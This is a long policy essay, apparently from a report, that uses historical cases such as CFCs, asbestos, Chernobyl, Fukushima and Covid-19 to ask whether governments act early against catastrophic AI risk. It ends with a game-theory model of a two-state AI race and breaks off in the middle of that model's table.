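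Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but the Y2K bug was real. A laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome test because its computer miscalculated their ages. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, since countries that had prepared much less also reported few failures. But those countries may have benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers.

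Governments had an unusually easy task here. Everyone knew when the problem would arrive and how to fix it, and a bank that ignored it would suffer most of the consequences itself. Officials mainly had to push organisations to protect their own interests a little sooner.

The threat from asteroids has no fixed deadline. In 1980 scientists led by Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which it largely did. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres by 2020, but NASA missed that target by a wide margin, partly because it lacked money. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, in a mission that cost about $325 million.

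An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any century is about

100 ÷ 500,000 = 0.02%.

Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the next century is 500 times as high. Governments evidently do not respond in proportion to the estimated size of a danger. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and show their work, but nobody can derive Ord's figure from the laws of physics. Looking for asteroids also costs little, employs scientists and engineers, and takes nothing away from any industry. The search for asteroids therefore shows only that officials will buy telescopes in response to a probability.

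### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government study published in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 workers examined. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only some kinds of work, and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. In 1999 Britain banned the last type still in use. Mesothelioma, which usually takes decades to appear, still kills more than 2,000 people a year there.

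The American EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos and issued it in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of it because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. The EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save three lives over 13 years and cost at least $128 million, or about $43 million per life. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos in commercial use until 2024.

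Cost-benefit analysis, which had helped the ozone treaty, therefore weakened the case for the asbestos ban. A ban on new products couldn't remove the asbestos already in buildings and in people's lungs, so the agency could count as a benefit only the small part of the total harm that the ban would prevent. If a government waits long enough, action may no longer look worth the cost, even though it would have been worth it earlier.

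The American engineer Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded petrol and CFCs, found in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run smoothly. After five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, New York City banned the fuel and its makers suspended sales. At a federal conference in 1925, public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the population. A government committee studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Industry-funded research dominated the subject for the next forty years.

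In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that industry had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies far above its natural level. The United States issued its first national rules on lead in petrol in 1973, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet limits on other pollutants. Carmakers, a large industry, therefore wanted unleaded petrol too. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, but an appeals court ruled in 1976 that the EPA could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990.

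The two court cases differed in the law that applied and in the evidence the judges demanded. An agency convinced of a danger won one case and lost the other. This supports the second position, but a lack of conviction also contributed to the long delays before 1973. Asbestos and lead companies spent decades encouraging doubt that ordinary exposure was harmful, and many officials accepted their claims.

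### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two teams of virologists each made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In such "gain-of-function" research, scientists give an organism new abilities, often to learn what might evolve in nature. Critics warned that an altered virus could escape, and flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year.

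In 2014 staff at a federal laboratory in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. That October the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH soon allowed ten to continue. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review process that examined only a handful of projects over the next several years.

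The Biden administration announced broader rules in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The day before they took effect, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write replacement rules. The officials missed that deadline in September 2025. Trump's order also asked for a plan to extend oversight to research that receives no federal funding, a gap that had existed since the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976.

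Officials acted on this danger, but they had trouble settling on a rule. Most of the measures were conditions on grants, so each administration could change them without a vote in Congress. The scientists who do the research also know most about its risks, and they disagree over whether it helps prevent pandemics. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, concede that the funding pause and the accidents of 2014 seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but they think the recombinant DNA guidelines prove that self-regulation is possible.

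### Two systematic searches

Two groups concerned about AI have looked for historical precedents more methodically. In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policymakers had handled events that resembled the invention of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of a good comparison: the threat comes at an unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, dealing with it requires difficult global coordination, it also requires careful work in advance, policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

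Sinick rejected most of his cases as poor matches. In his view, climate change would do much less expected damage than AI, and most of it would fall on poor countries rather than on policymakers. Solar storms could disrupt power grids, but even the highest damage estimate he found, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with the roughly $13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans. Smallpox had killed people for millennia before governments agreed to eradicate it, so governments already had long experience of the threat.

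The financial crisis worried Sinick most. Officials failed to prevent it even though it hurt people in power as well as everyone else. Some officials dismissed warnings about excessive debt, including Brooksley Born's, and some risks fell outside the duties of any agency. Sinick called this a small but significant challenge to the view that policymakers will deal successfully with AI. He also thought leaders had made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis, even though they had every personal reason to avoid a nuclear war.

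The study is thin, as MIRI acknowledged. Sinick's account of the financial crisis rests on one book, and for CFCs he had summarised only the first hundred pages of another. He thought the ozone case might show governments acting surprisingly fast, but that it needed more research. He also rejected climate change as a comparison partly on the assumption that AI is much more dangerous, and many officials would need convincing of that.

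*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a broader search by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, with little support from other scientists and little feedback on whether their efforts were succeeding. Its researchers searched the internet, asked colleagues and offered a bounty for suggestions. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Two of the criteria, how early people had acted and how little feedback they had, made up more than two thirds of the total score.

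| Case | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research from Germany (for comparison) | 7.24 |
| Early warnings of antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Preparation for solar storms | 6.74 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| Year 2000 computer fault | 5.76 |
| Asilomar conference (for comparison) | 5.70 |
| Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 |

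The survey found no clear example of what the researcher was looking for, though six cases seemed worth further study. Patterson scored low because he was responding to a problem that already existed, and the solution was straightforward once it was politically possible. The Y2K bug was easy to fix even late. The researcher spent only half an hour on each case, so the exact ranking means little, and more than half of the cases could have scored above Szilárd within the researcher's own margins of error.

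AI Impacts found that even people who seemed to be preparing for something unprecedented could usually learn from smaller or similar events. The cases averaged only 3.8 on the scale for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. AI Impacts suggested that feedback may be common enough that people working on AI will get it too, or that AI may be an unusual problem that people have to solve on the first attempt. The AI incidents of 2026 gave developers and officials some feedback on limited failures, but not on whether the same safeguards would hold against far more capable systems.

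The survey covered foresight by anyone, including individual scientists, rather than decisions by governments. It therefore cannot show how often a convinced government acts.

### Averted disasters and false alarms

A list of famous cases cannot show how often governments act before a disaster. When a government prevents one, nothing happens, and the danger may look exaggerated afterwards. Many people came to regard the year 2000 computer bug as a hoax. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by an American free-market group about a decade after the Montreal Protocol, argued that the threat to the ozone layer had been much less serious than claimed. Scientists could answer him with measurements of ozone loss and chlorine, but most successful prevention leaves no such record.

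Suppose scientists issue 100 credible warnings, half of the dangers are real, and governments act early on 30 of the warnings. If early action always works, none of those 30 cases ends in disaster, and people may remember only five of them as successes. About 35 of the other 70 warnings are followed by disasters that everyone remembers, and the rest are false alarms. Someone working from memory would count five successes among 40 cases, or about 13%, even though governments acted early on 30% of the warnings.

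The bias can also favor successes. Writers who want to show that cooperation is possible choose the Montreal Protocol, and those who admire scientific self-restraint choose Asilomar. Participants in both wrote about them at length. Hindsight also affects which warnings writers choose. Rowland and Molina look credible now that they have won a Nobel Prize, but many scientists and companies attacked their theory in 1974. Nobody has kept a list of equally serious warnings from 1974 that turned out to be wrong.

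The seven cases in this comparison can show that early action is possible and suggest what made it easier, but they cannot establish how likely a government is to act on AI risk before a disaster.

### What made early action easier

When action came early, some influential group stood to lose little or even to profit. Makers of spray cans already had other propellants, DuPont hoped to sell expensive substitutes, and biologists could soon return to work. Asbestos and lead producers, by contrast, faced the loss of their main product. Leaded petrol began to disappear once carmakers needed it gone, so conflicting interests among businesses may matter as much as the strength of the scientific warning.

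AI has no obvious substitute. A company can replace one propellant with another and sell the same hairspray, but a less capable model is a worse product for most customers. Many consumers gave up CFC sprays voluntarily, whereas users of AI would lose something they value. A safer way of building equally capable systems would change this, and companies that mastered it might support strict rules, as DuPont did. They might also write the rules to exclude competitors, as Stigler would expect.

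Like CFCs, AI has few producers. The EPA listed only five American makers of bulk CFCs in 1978, and a small number of companies develop frontier models. Officials can identify the firms they would have to regulate, which was harder with the thousands of employers who used asbestos. But the NIH guidelines bound biologists only through federal funding, and frontier developers don't depend on research grants, so governments would need legislation or existing emergency powers to bind them.

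The benefits of acting alone are also less certain for AI than they were for CFCs. The EPA could estimate that the United States would gain from cutting its own CFCs whatever other countries did. An American halt to AI training would reduce the danger from American laboratories, but its total effect would depend on how developers elsewhere responded.

Officials convinced of AI risk would have stronger personal reasons to worry about it than earlier officials had to worry about asbestos, which mostly killed factory and building workers. But Sinick's examples from 2008 and 1962 suggest that self-interest doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence.

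Timing may be the most important difference. The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and a 50% cut. Governments tightened it as scientists learned more, and it eventually covered more than 90 chemicals. NIH could relax its guidelines as experience accumulated without an accident. Regulators can correct an early AI rule in the same way if the first serious failures are small enough to learn from. Governments had about 13 years between the first warning about the ozone layer and the treaty, and the layer had begun to collapse over Antarctica before anyone noticed.

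## Whether technocratic and capable states handle catastrophic risk better

The technocratic argument combines trained leaders, officials who can carry out orders and freedom from electoral pressure, but a government can have any of these without the others. Some Brazilian towns have elected engineers as mayors, the Netherlands has an able civil service under politicians who answer to voters, and the Soviet Union held no competitive elections but often couldn't keep its shops supplied. Each of the three therefore needs a separate test, and the Covid-19 pandemic offers some evidence on all of them.

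### Preparedness scores and the pandemic

In October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a new disease, two American organisations published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared* (2019) reported that the average score was about 40 out of 100 and that no country was fully prepared. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second.

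The United States and the United Kingdom then did badly in the pandemic. World Health Organization estimates, reproduced in *From disease- to people-centred pandemic management*, compare deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number expected without a pandemic. Deaths were 15.1% higher than expected in the United States and 12.0% higher in the United Kingdom, but only 3.8% higher in Canada and 1.5% higher in Thailand. Japan and Norway had slightly fewer deaths than expected, and Peru had nearly twice as many as expected.

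*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, Lancet, 2022) is the largest attempt to explain such differences, and covers 177 countries up to September 2021. It estimated how many people had caught the virus in each country and what share of them had died. It adjusted the infection rates for climate, altitude, income and population density, and the death rates for age, obesity, smoking and other risks. It then compared the adjusted rates with 28 indicators, one at a time.

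| Indicator | Fewer infections? | Fewer deaths per infection? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness scores | No clear link | No clear link |
| Health-care capacity | No clear link | No clear link |
| Government effectiveness | No clear link | No clear link |
| Electoral democracy | No clear link | No clear link |
| Low corruption | Yes | No clear link |
| Trust in government | Yes | No clear link |
| Trust in other people | Yes | No clear link |

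If the links between trust and infections are causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and raising trust between people to that level would have cut them by about 40%. Bollyky and colleagues also found that countries with more trust and less corruption vaccinated more of their people, at least among countries rich enough to get vaccines easily. They think the preparedness scores did not reflect poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

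The team notes that a comparison of countries cannot establish causes. About 60% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained, and the infection figures were themselves estimates from models. Because the team tested 28 indicators, it set a strict significance threshold, which a modest effect of capacity could easily have failed to meet. It also adjusted for national income before testing capacity. Rich countries can afford better administrations, so this adjustment may have removed part of capacity's effect.

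Later studies have been more favorable to the index. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more fully, which makes them look worse in a naive comparison. The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so the countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

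Higher scores were also associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 across the 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Most of the association disappeared when the study compared advanced economies only with one another and emerging economies only with one another. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the 2021 edition of the index and emerging ones 47, so a high score partly reflected a country's wealth. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that richer countries tended to have lower excess mortality after adjusting for age, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

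General wealth and administrative strength probably helped, but a checklist of plans and laboratories was of little use in predicting which of two similar countries would do better. The same caution applies to the 2026 scores for national AI governance. Trust may matter less for AI, at least at first, because an order to halt a training run needs the cooperation of a few companies and their suppliers, while a lockdown needs that of millions of people.

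### Mayors with scientific training

The United States had some of the world's best epidemiologists in 2020, but they didn't hold the highest offices. Testing whether expertise in office helps requires many otherwise similar places, some led by scientists and some not. Brazil's more than 5,500 municipalities come close to meeting that requirement.

*When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023), a conference paper, studied the 2016 mayoral elections in 98 municipalities where a scientific candidate came first or second. It counted candidates as scientific if they had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and had worked in such a field for at least six months, but it excluded medical doctors. The paper compared towns where the scientific candidate barely won with towns where he or she barely lost. Towns that elect an engineer by a landslide may differ from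 other towns in many ways, but when a few hundred votes decide the result, who wins is nearly a matter of chance.

One study's preferred estimate is that having a mayor with scientific training reduced Covid-19 deaths by 103 and hospital admissions by 376 per 100,000 people between March and November 2020. These mayors seem to have adopted more restrictions, such as compulsory masks, which would explain how they saved lives.

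The estimated reduction in deaths is too large to take at face value, because it exceeds the average of 87 deaths per 100,000 in the whole sample. The estimate for restrictions has a similar problem. Nearby towns with other mayors had adopted 3.9 of the five measures on average, and the estimated 2.2 more under scientific mayors would imply a total of about six out of five. Both results are technically possible, because the method estimates the gap at the exact point where an election is tied, and towns there could have started from a worse position. But the deaths estimate is based on about 35 towns and the restrictions estimate on 22. Given the published margin of error, the true reduction in deaths could be anywhere from about 25 to 180 per 100,000. In the full sample, towns with scientific mayors had slightly more deaths than the others, 95 per 100,000 compared with 80.

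Other studies of mayors suggest some caution about the method. Bruce, Cavgias and colleagues (2021), in *Under pressure*, also compared close Brazilian elections and concluded that women mayors reduced deaths. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Can Electoral Incentives Explain Gender Differences in Leaders' Behavior?* (2023) reports that towns led by women had higher death rates than those led by men early in the pandemic and lower ones towards the end of 2020. In Italy, *The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (2025) found that mayors with a college education reduced excess deaths in the first wave but not the second, perhaps because education helps most when nobody yet knows what to do.

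*The impact of accountability on local officials' behavior* reports that Chinese cities had 61% fewer confirmed cases under mayors with science or engineering degrees than under mayors with liberal-arts degrees. But local officials had good reason to report few cases, and the same calculation gives an effect of nearly 100% for a mayor's title, which is hard to believe.

Together, these studies make it more likely than not that a technical education helps a leader respond to a new danger, though nobody knows by how much. Dos Passos and Cubillos suggest that giving Brazilian politicians direct access to research might work just as well as electing more engineers as mayors. The mayors they studied faced a visible epidemic and had advice from the world's health agencies, so the results don't show whether engineers are better at recognising a danger that experts still dispute.

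### Freedom from elections

China had the lowest infection rate in the Lancet study, about one person in 1,000 by September 2021. Its government, with no opposition party able to object, locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, on 23 January 2020 and afterwards stopped most outbreaks with mass testing and strict quarantine. The same system had also delayed the response. In early January, the Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease, and officials did not tell the public until 20 January that it was spreading between people.

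China kept trying to eliminate every COVID-19 outbreak long after vaccines and a more infectious variant had changed the policy's benefits and drawbacks. It then abandoned the policy within weeks, in December 2022, when many of its oldest citizens had not had enough vaccine doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the following two months. The government was extremely good at carrying out its policy but much worse at noticing when the policy no longer suited the circumstances.

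Natural disasters provide a longer record. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn examined deaths from earthquakes, floods, storms, landslides and extreme temperatures in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. Kahn calculated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

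Income, democracy and good institutions tend to occur together, so a sample of 73 countries can't cleanly separate their effects. Earthquakes and floods are also familiar dangers, so governments can learn from past ones. But Kahn's results count against the idea that elections are mainly an obstacle to safety. American voters may not reward preparedness, as Healy and Malhotra found, but politicians who have to face voters after a disaster have one more reason to prevent deaths than unelected officials do. The Lancet study found that neither democracies nor autocracies had a clear advantage in handling Covid-19.

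### The one-child policy

China's one-child policy is probably the clearest case of technical experts persuading a powerful government to act on a forecast of catastrophe. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh described it in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) and in a later book, *Just One Child*. The central figure was Song Jian, a missile guidance expert who came across mathematical models of population on a trip to Europe in 1978. The models owed much to the Club of Rome, a group that warned of global collapse through overuse of resources. Back in Beijing, Song and a few colleagues applied the mathematics of control systems to China's population, treating the birth rate as something to steer, like the course of a missile.

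Song's team calculated that if women went on having three children each, as they had in 1975, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. The figure is easy to reproduce roughly. Women need about 2.1 children each to keep a population constant, so with three children every generation is 3 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.43 times as large as the last. China had about 980 million people in 1980, and four generations later it would have had

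0.98 billion × 1.43⁴ ≈ 4.1 billion.

Song's arithmetic was correct, but his assumption was already out of date. The average number of children per woman had fallen from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979 under an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families, and it was still falling. In Schubert's terms, Song had issued a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, and leaders treated it as a prediction.

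Greenhalgh attributes Song Jian's success largely to prestige. The Cultural Revolution had nearly destroyed the social sciences, and many Chinese demographers were working with hand calculators, while defence scientists had kept their institutes, their computers and the leadership's confidence. Their charts looked exact, and few people who saw them could question the method. At a conference in Chengdu in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial Party school, objected that a one-child policy would be cruel to peasants and would leave too few young people to support the old. He proposed allowing two children, born late and well apart. In September 1980, the Party asked its members to have only one child.

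The state was able to enforce its one-child limit on a large scale. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them under compulsion. Protests and violence in the countryside led officials to relax the rules the next year, allowing many rural couples to have a second child if the first was a girl. Families who wanted sons used sex-selective abortion, and by the early 2000s about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. From 1985 the government allowed Liang to test his two-child proposal in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, where the population grew slightly more slowly than the national average. Chinese demographers formally asked the government to change the policy in 2004, but it kept the one-child limit until the end of 2015. China's population began to shrink in 2022.

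Some historians think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. Senior leaders had been promoting one-child families since early 1979, before most of them had seen his figures, so he may have supplied a justification rather than the idea. Even if they are right, trained experts strengthened a mistaken belief instead of correcting it. The government had conviction, technical advice, few veto points and an administration that reached into every village, which is close to what admirers of technocracy hope for with AI.

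The case shows that a technical education in one field can make leaders overconfident in another, and that a state able to enforce a drastic rule may find it very hard to admit that the rule was unnecessary. The comparison with AI is limited because Song's models were fairly simple, and demographers elsewhere could have found the weak assumption quickly. Frontier AI has no settled theory that would let a critic do the same. The case also doesn't show that alarming forecasts are usually wrong. If a government had waited for proof about CFCs, it would have done much more damage to the ozone layer.

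### What Soviet experts did not know

By one common count, engineers made up 89% of the Soviet Politburo in 1986. The country also had excellent physicists and microbiologists, yet two of its worst accidents happened in their fields. In both, the people who needed to know about the danger could not find out.

In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died. The programme broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so the army couldn't admit what had happened. Local doctors had to work out for themselves that their patients had anthrax, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took away hospital records, though two pathologists hid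 some of their notes and tissue samples.

The government kept to its story about meat for 13 years and persuaded some Western scientists. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had found the story plausible but later led a team to the city to check it. In 1994, he and his colleagues published a map of where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory.

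The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a dangerous fault. Its emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction for a few seconds. The shutdown inserted control rods that absorb neutrons, but a section of graphite hung below each rod. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the power there rose.

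Specialists knew this because engineers had seen the effect during tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. A serious accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had also revealed other weaknesses in the design. The designers told other plants that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but then did nothing. The operators at Chernobyl had never learned how dangerous the fault was. During a badly run safety test they had withdrawn nearly all the rods, and when they pressed the button the power surged.

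Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the neighbouring town of almost 50,000 people. The government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Children went on drinking contaminated milk, which caused many of the thousands of thyroid cancers that followed. Once ordered, the evacuation took only a few hours and some 1,200 buses, but the same state had failed for three years to pass a warning from one group of engineers to another.

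Democracies can be secretive too. Frontier developers keep many details of their models private for commercial reasons, and a government that brought AI development under military control would add official secrecy. Some of that secrecy would be sensible, such as withholding instructions for a weapon. But the people who test a model and those who can switch it off need to know about earlier failures, including those at rival laboratories.

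### Fukushima

Japan in 2011 had expert engineers, a respected civil service, a free press and long experience of earthquakes and tsunamis. On 11 March, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for waves of about six metres. The water disabled the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Radiation killed few people, if any, in the short term, but more than 2,000 people, many of them elderly, later died from the strain and disruption of the disaster and evacuation.

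In 2002, a government panel warned that a great tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch of the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used this work to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked an outside committee of engineers to study the matter further and did not build a higher wall. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

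Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and relied on the companies for much of its technical knowledge, and some of its officials retired into industry jobs. In 2012 an independent parliamentary commission concluded that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. But in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, finding that the 2002 forecast had not been reliable enough for them to foresee the tsunami. Criminal convictions require a high standard of proof, however, and a regulator can reasonably demand a seawall on much weaker evidence.

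Another plant, at Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of similar height, but it shut down safely. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, largely because an engineer, Yanosuke Hirai, had insisted on that height in the 1960s. The same regulator oversaw both plants, so the difference came from the companies. A generally capable state can still leave a particular danger to the judgement of the company responsible for it. After the disaster, Japan created a new regulator outside the industry ministry and kept most of its reactors shut for years.

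### The Dutch flood defences

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people there. Johan van Veen, an engineer in the national water agency, had been warning since the 1930s that many dikes were too low. His superiors took him seriously enough to commission studies, and he submitted plans to close off the sea inlets days before the flood. But the country was still rebuilding after the war, and ministers thought other work was more urgent. The government had expertise and administrative skill, but it still took a disaster to get it to pay for better flood defences.

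It acted quickly afterwards. A commission began work within three weeks, and the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated for it how high a dike ought to be. His method was to keep raising it until the next increase would cost more than the flood damage it prevented. Suppose a flood would cost €50 billion, each extra metre costs €1 billion and makes a flood ten times less likely, and the present chance is 1 in 1,000 a year. The next metre cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000 and prevents average damage of

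€50 billion × (0.001 − 0.0001) = €45 million a year.

At a 3% interest rate, that stream of savings is worth €1.5 billion today, so the metre is worth building. A further metre is not worth building because it would save only a tenth as much.

The commission recommended that the dikes protecting the most populous region should withstand any storm surge expected more often than once in 10,000 years. Parliament passed a law in 1958, and the work continued through several generations of politicians until engineers finished the last great barrier in 1997. In the 1970s, fishermen and environmentalists persuaded the government to replace a planned dam across one estuary with gates that close only in a storm, which cost more but preserved the tidal habitat. Since 2012 a separate fund, protected by law, has paid for flood defence, so ministers don't have to make the case for it afresh each year.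 Regional water boards, which are older than the Dutch state, have elected members and raise their own taxes.

Dutch voters have supported flood prevention for seventy years without another comparable flood, which answers one worry about democracies. The Dutch example is less reassuring about whether democracies act in time. Flood risk is also better understood than AI risk. Engineers know how a dike that is a little too low fails, and Van Dantzig could estimate his probabilities from decades of recorded water levels, while nobody has comparable records for loss of control over AI.

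### Competence and silence

A state can also be good at hiding its failures. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, takes this idea from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but ministers and secretaries controlled which documents reached them. In a story from the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had contradicted him. After that, the emperor could still give orders but had no way to learn the truth. Niu thinks AI systems that select and summarise documents and draft decisions could put modern officials in a similar position. An official who can approve a polished draft in a minute has little reason to spend a day checking the evidence behind it.

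The article tests one implication, that states with more digital administration have fewer publicly known AI failures. The data are 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The main model uses a United Nations score for online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 in that score was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident in that country the following year. The score had no clear relation to the number of incidents per person.

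Niu's study gives the theory very weak statistical support. The main result just misses the usual standard of significance. A second model's result meets it, but only six of the ten countries contribute to that estimate. The database also depends on news reports, and many AI incidents involve private companies that have little to do with online public services. Niu calls the study a plausibility probe and acknowledges that it can't show whether capable states hide their failures or have fewer of them.

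The two scandals that Niu describes are more persuasive. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme ran for about four years and used an unlawful method to automatically accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents receiving childcare benefits as suspected fraudsters, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Both administrations were efficient enough to do great harm before complaints reached anyone who would stop them. The Dutch state also manages the dikes, which fits Fukuyama's point that capacity varies from one function to another.

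### Better judgement or greater force

Capacity can improve the outcome in two ways, by making a government more likely to believe what is true and by increasing the effect of whatever it decides. Suppose a government is right about a danger with probability *q*. If it is right, acting prevents harm worth 1, and if it is wrong, acting causes harm worth *h*. Its power to carry out decisions, *c*, multiplies both. The average benefit of acting is then

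*c* × [*q* − (1 − *q*) × *h*].

With *q* at 80% and *h* at 1, the benefit is 0.6*c*, so a more powerful government does more good. If *h* is 5, meaning a mistaken policy does five times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the benefit is −0.2*c*, and more power makes things worse. That government would do better to raise *q* above 83% before acquiring new enforcement powers. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction would set *h* very low, since no rule could do comparable harm, and would want the government to have those powers at once.

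On the evidence here, administrative capacity mostly increases *c*. China could enforce one-child families and lock down a city of 11 million, and the Soviet Union could evacuate a town in an afternoon, but these abilities did not help either government discover that it was mistaken. Technical training in office may raise *q* somewhat, as the studies of mayors suggest, though Song Jian's influence shows that it can also lower *q*. The people who corrected mistaken beliefs were usually outside the government's control, such as the Swedish technicians who detected the fallout, or Meselson's team with its map.

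Alemanno (2020), in *Taming COVID-19 by Regulation*, observed that politicians improvised and ignored the sophisticated methods for judging risk that experts had spent years developing. He proposed making decision-makers answer publicly for departing from expert advice. The one-child policy suggests that experts should also have to answer publicly, including to critics from outside their field.

For AI, this would mean giving independent testers access to unreleased models and the right to publish what they find, either before creating the power to order a halt or at the same time. The most capable states need this most, because they would act on a mistaken belief about AI as efficiently as on a correct one.

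## Whether rivalry stops a convinced government

A government may believe the warnings about AI and have able officials, yet still not act because a rival country would keep developing the technology. Muehlhauser's hockey players who went without helmets had the same problem. Their league could solve it with a rule, but no comparable authority governs the United States and China. A simple game-theory model can show how a rival's influence on the government's decision depends on how dangerous the government thinks the race is.

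### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, or to restrain their developers. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice. If both restrain their developers, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one races and all goes well, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. In an even race each gets 0, and each loses 100 in a catastrophe.

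Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if one state races and *q* the chance if both do. *q* is higher because there are two projects that could go wrong and each has less time for safety work. One state's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 5 | −10 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* |
| Race | 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* | −100*q* |

Three sets of beliefs lead to three different decisions.

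| Belief | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2%, *q* = 4% | Restrain 5, race 7.8 | Restrain −11.8, race −4 | Race in both cases |
| *p* = 10%, *q* = 15% | Restrain 5, race −1 | Restrain −19, race −15 | Do what the rival does |
| *p* = 10%, *q* = 25% | Restrain 5, race −1 | Restrain −19, race −25 | Restrain in both cases |

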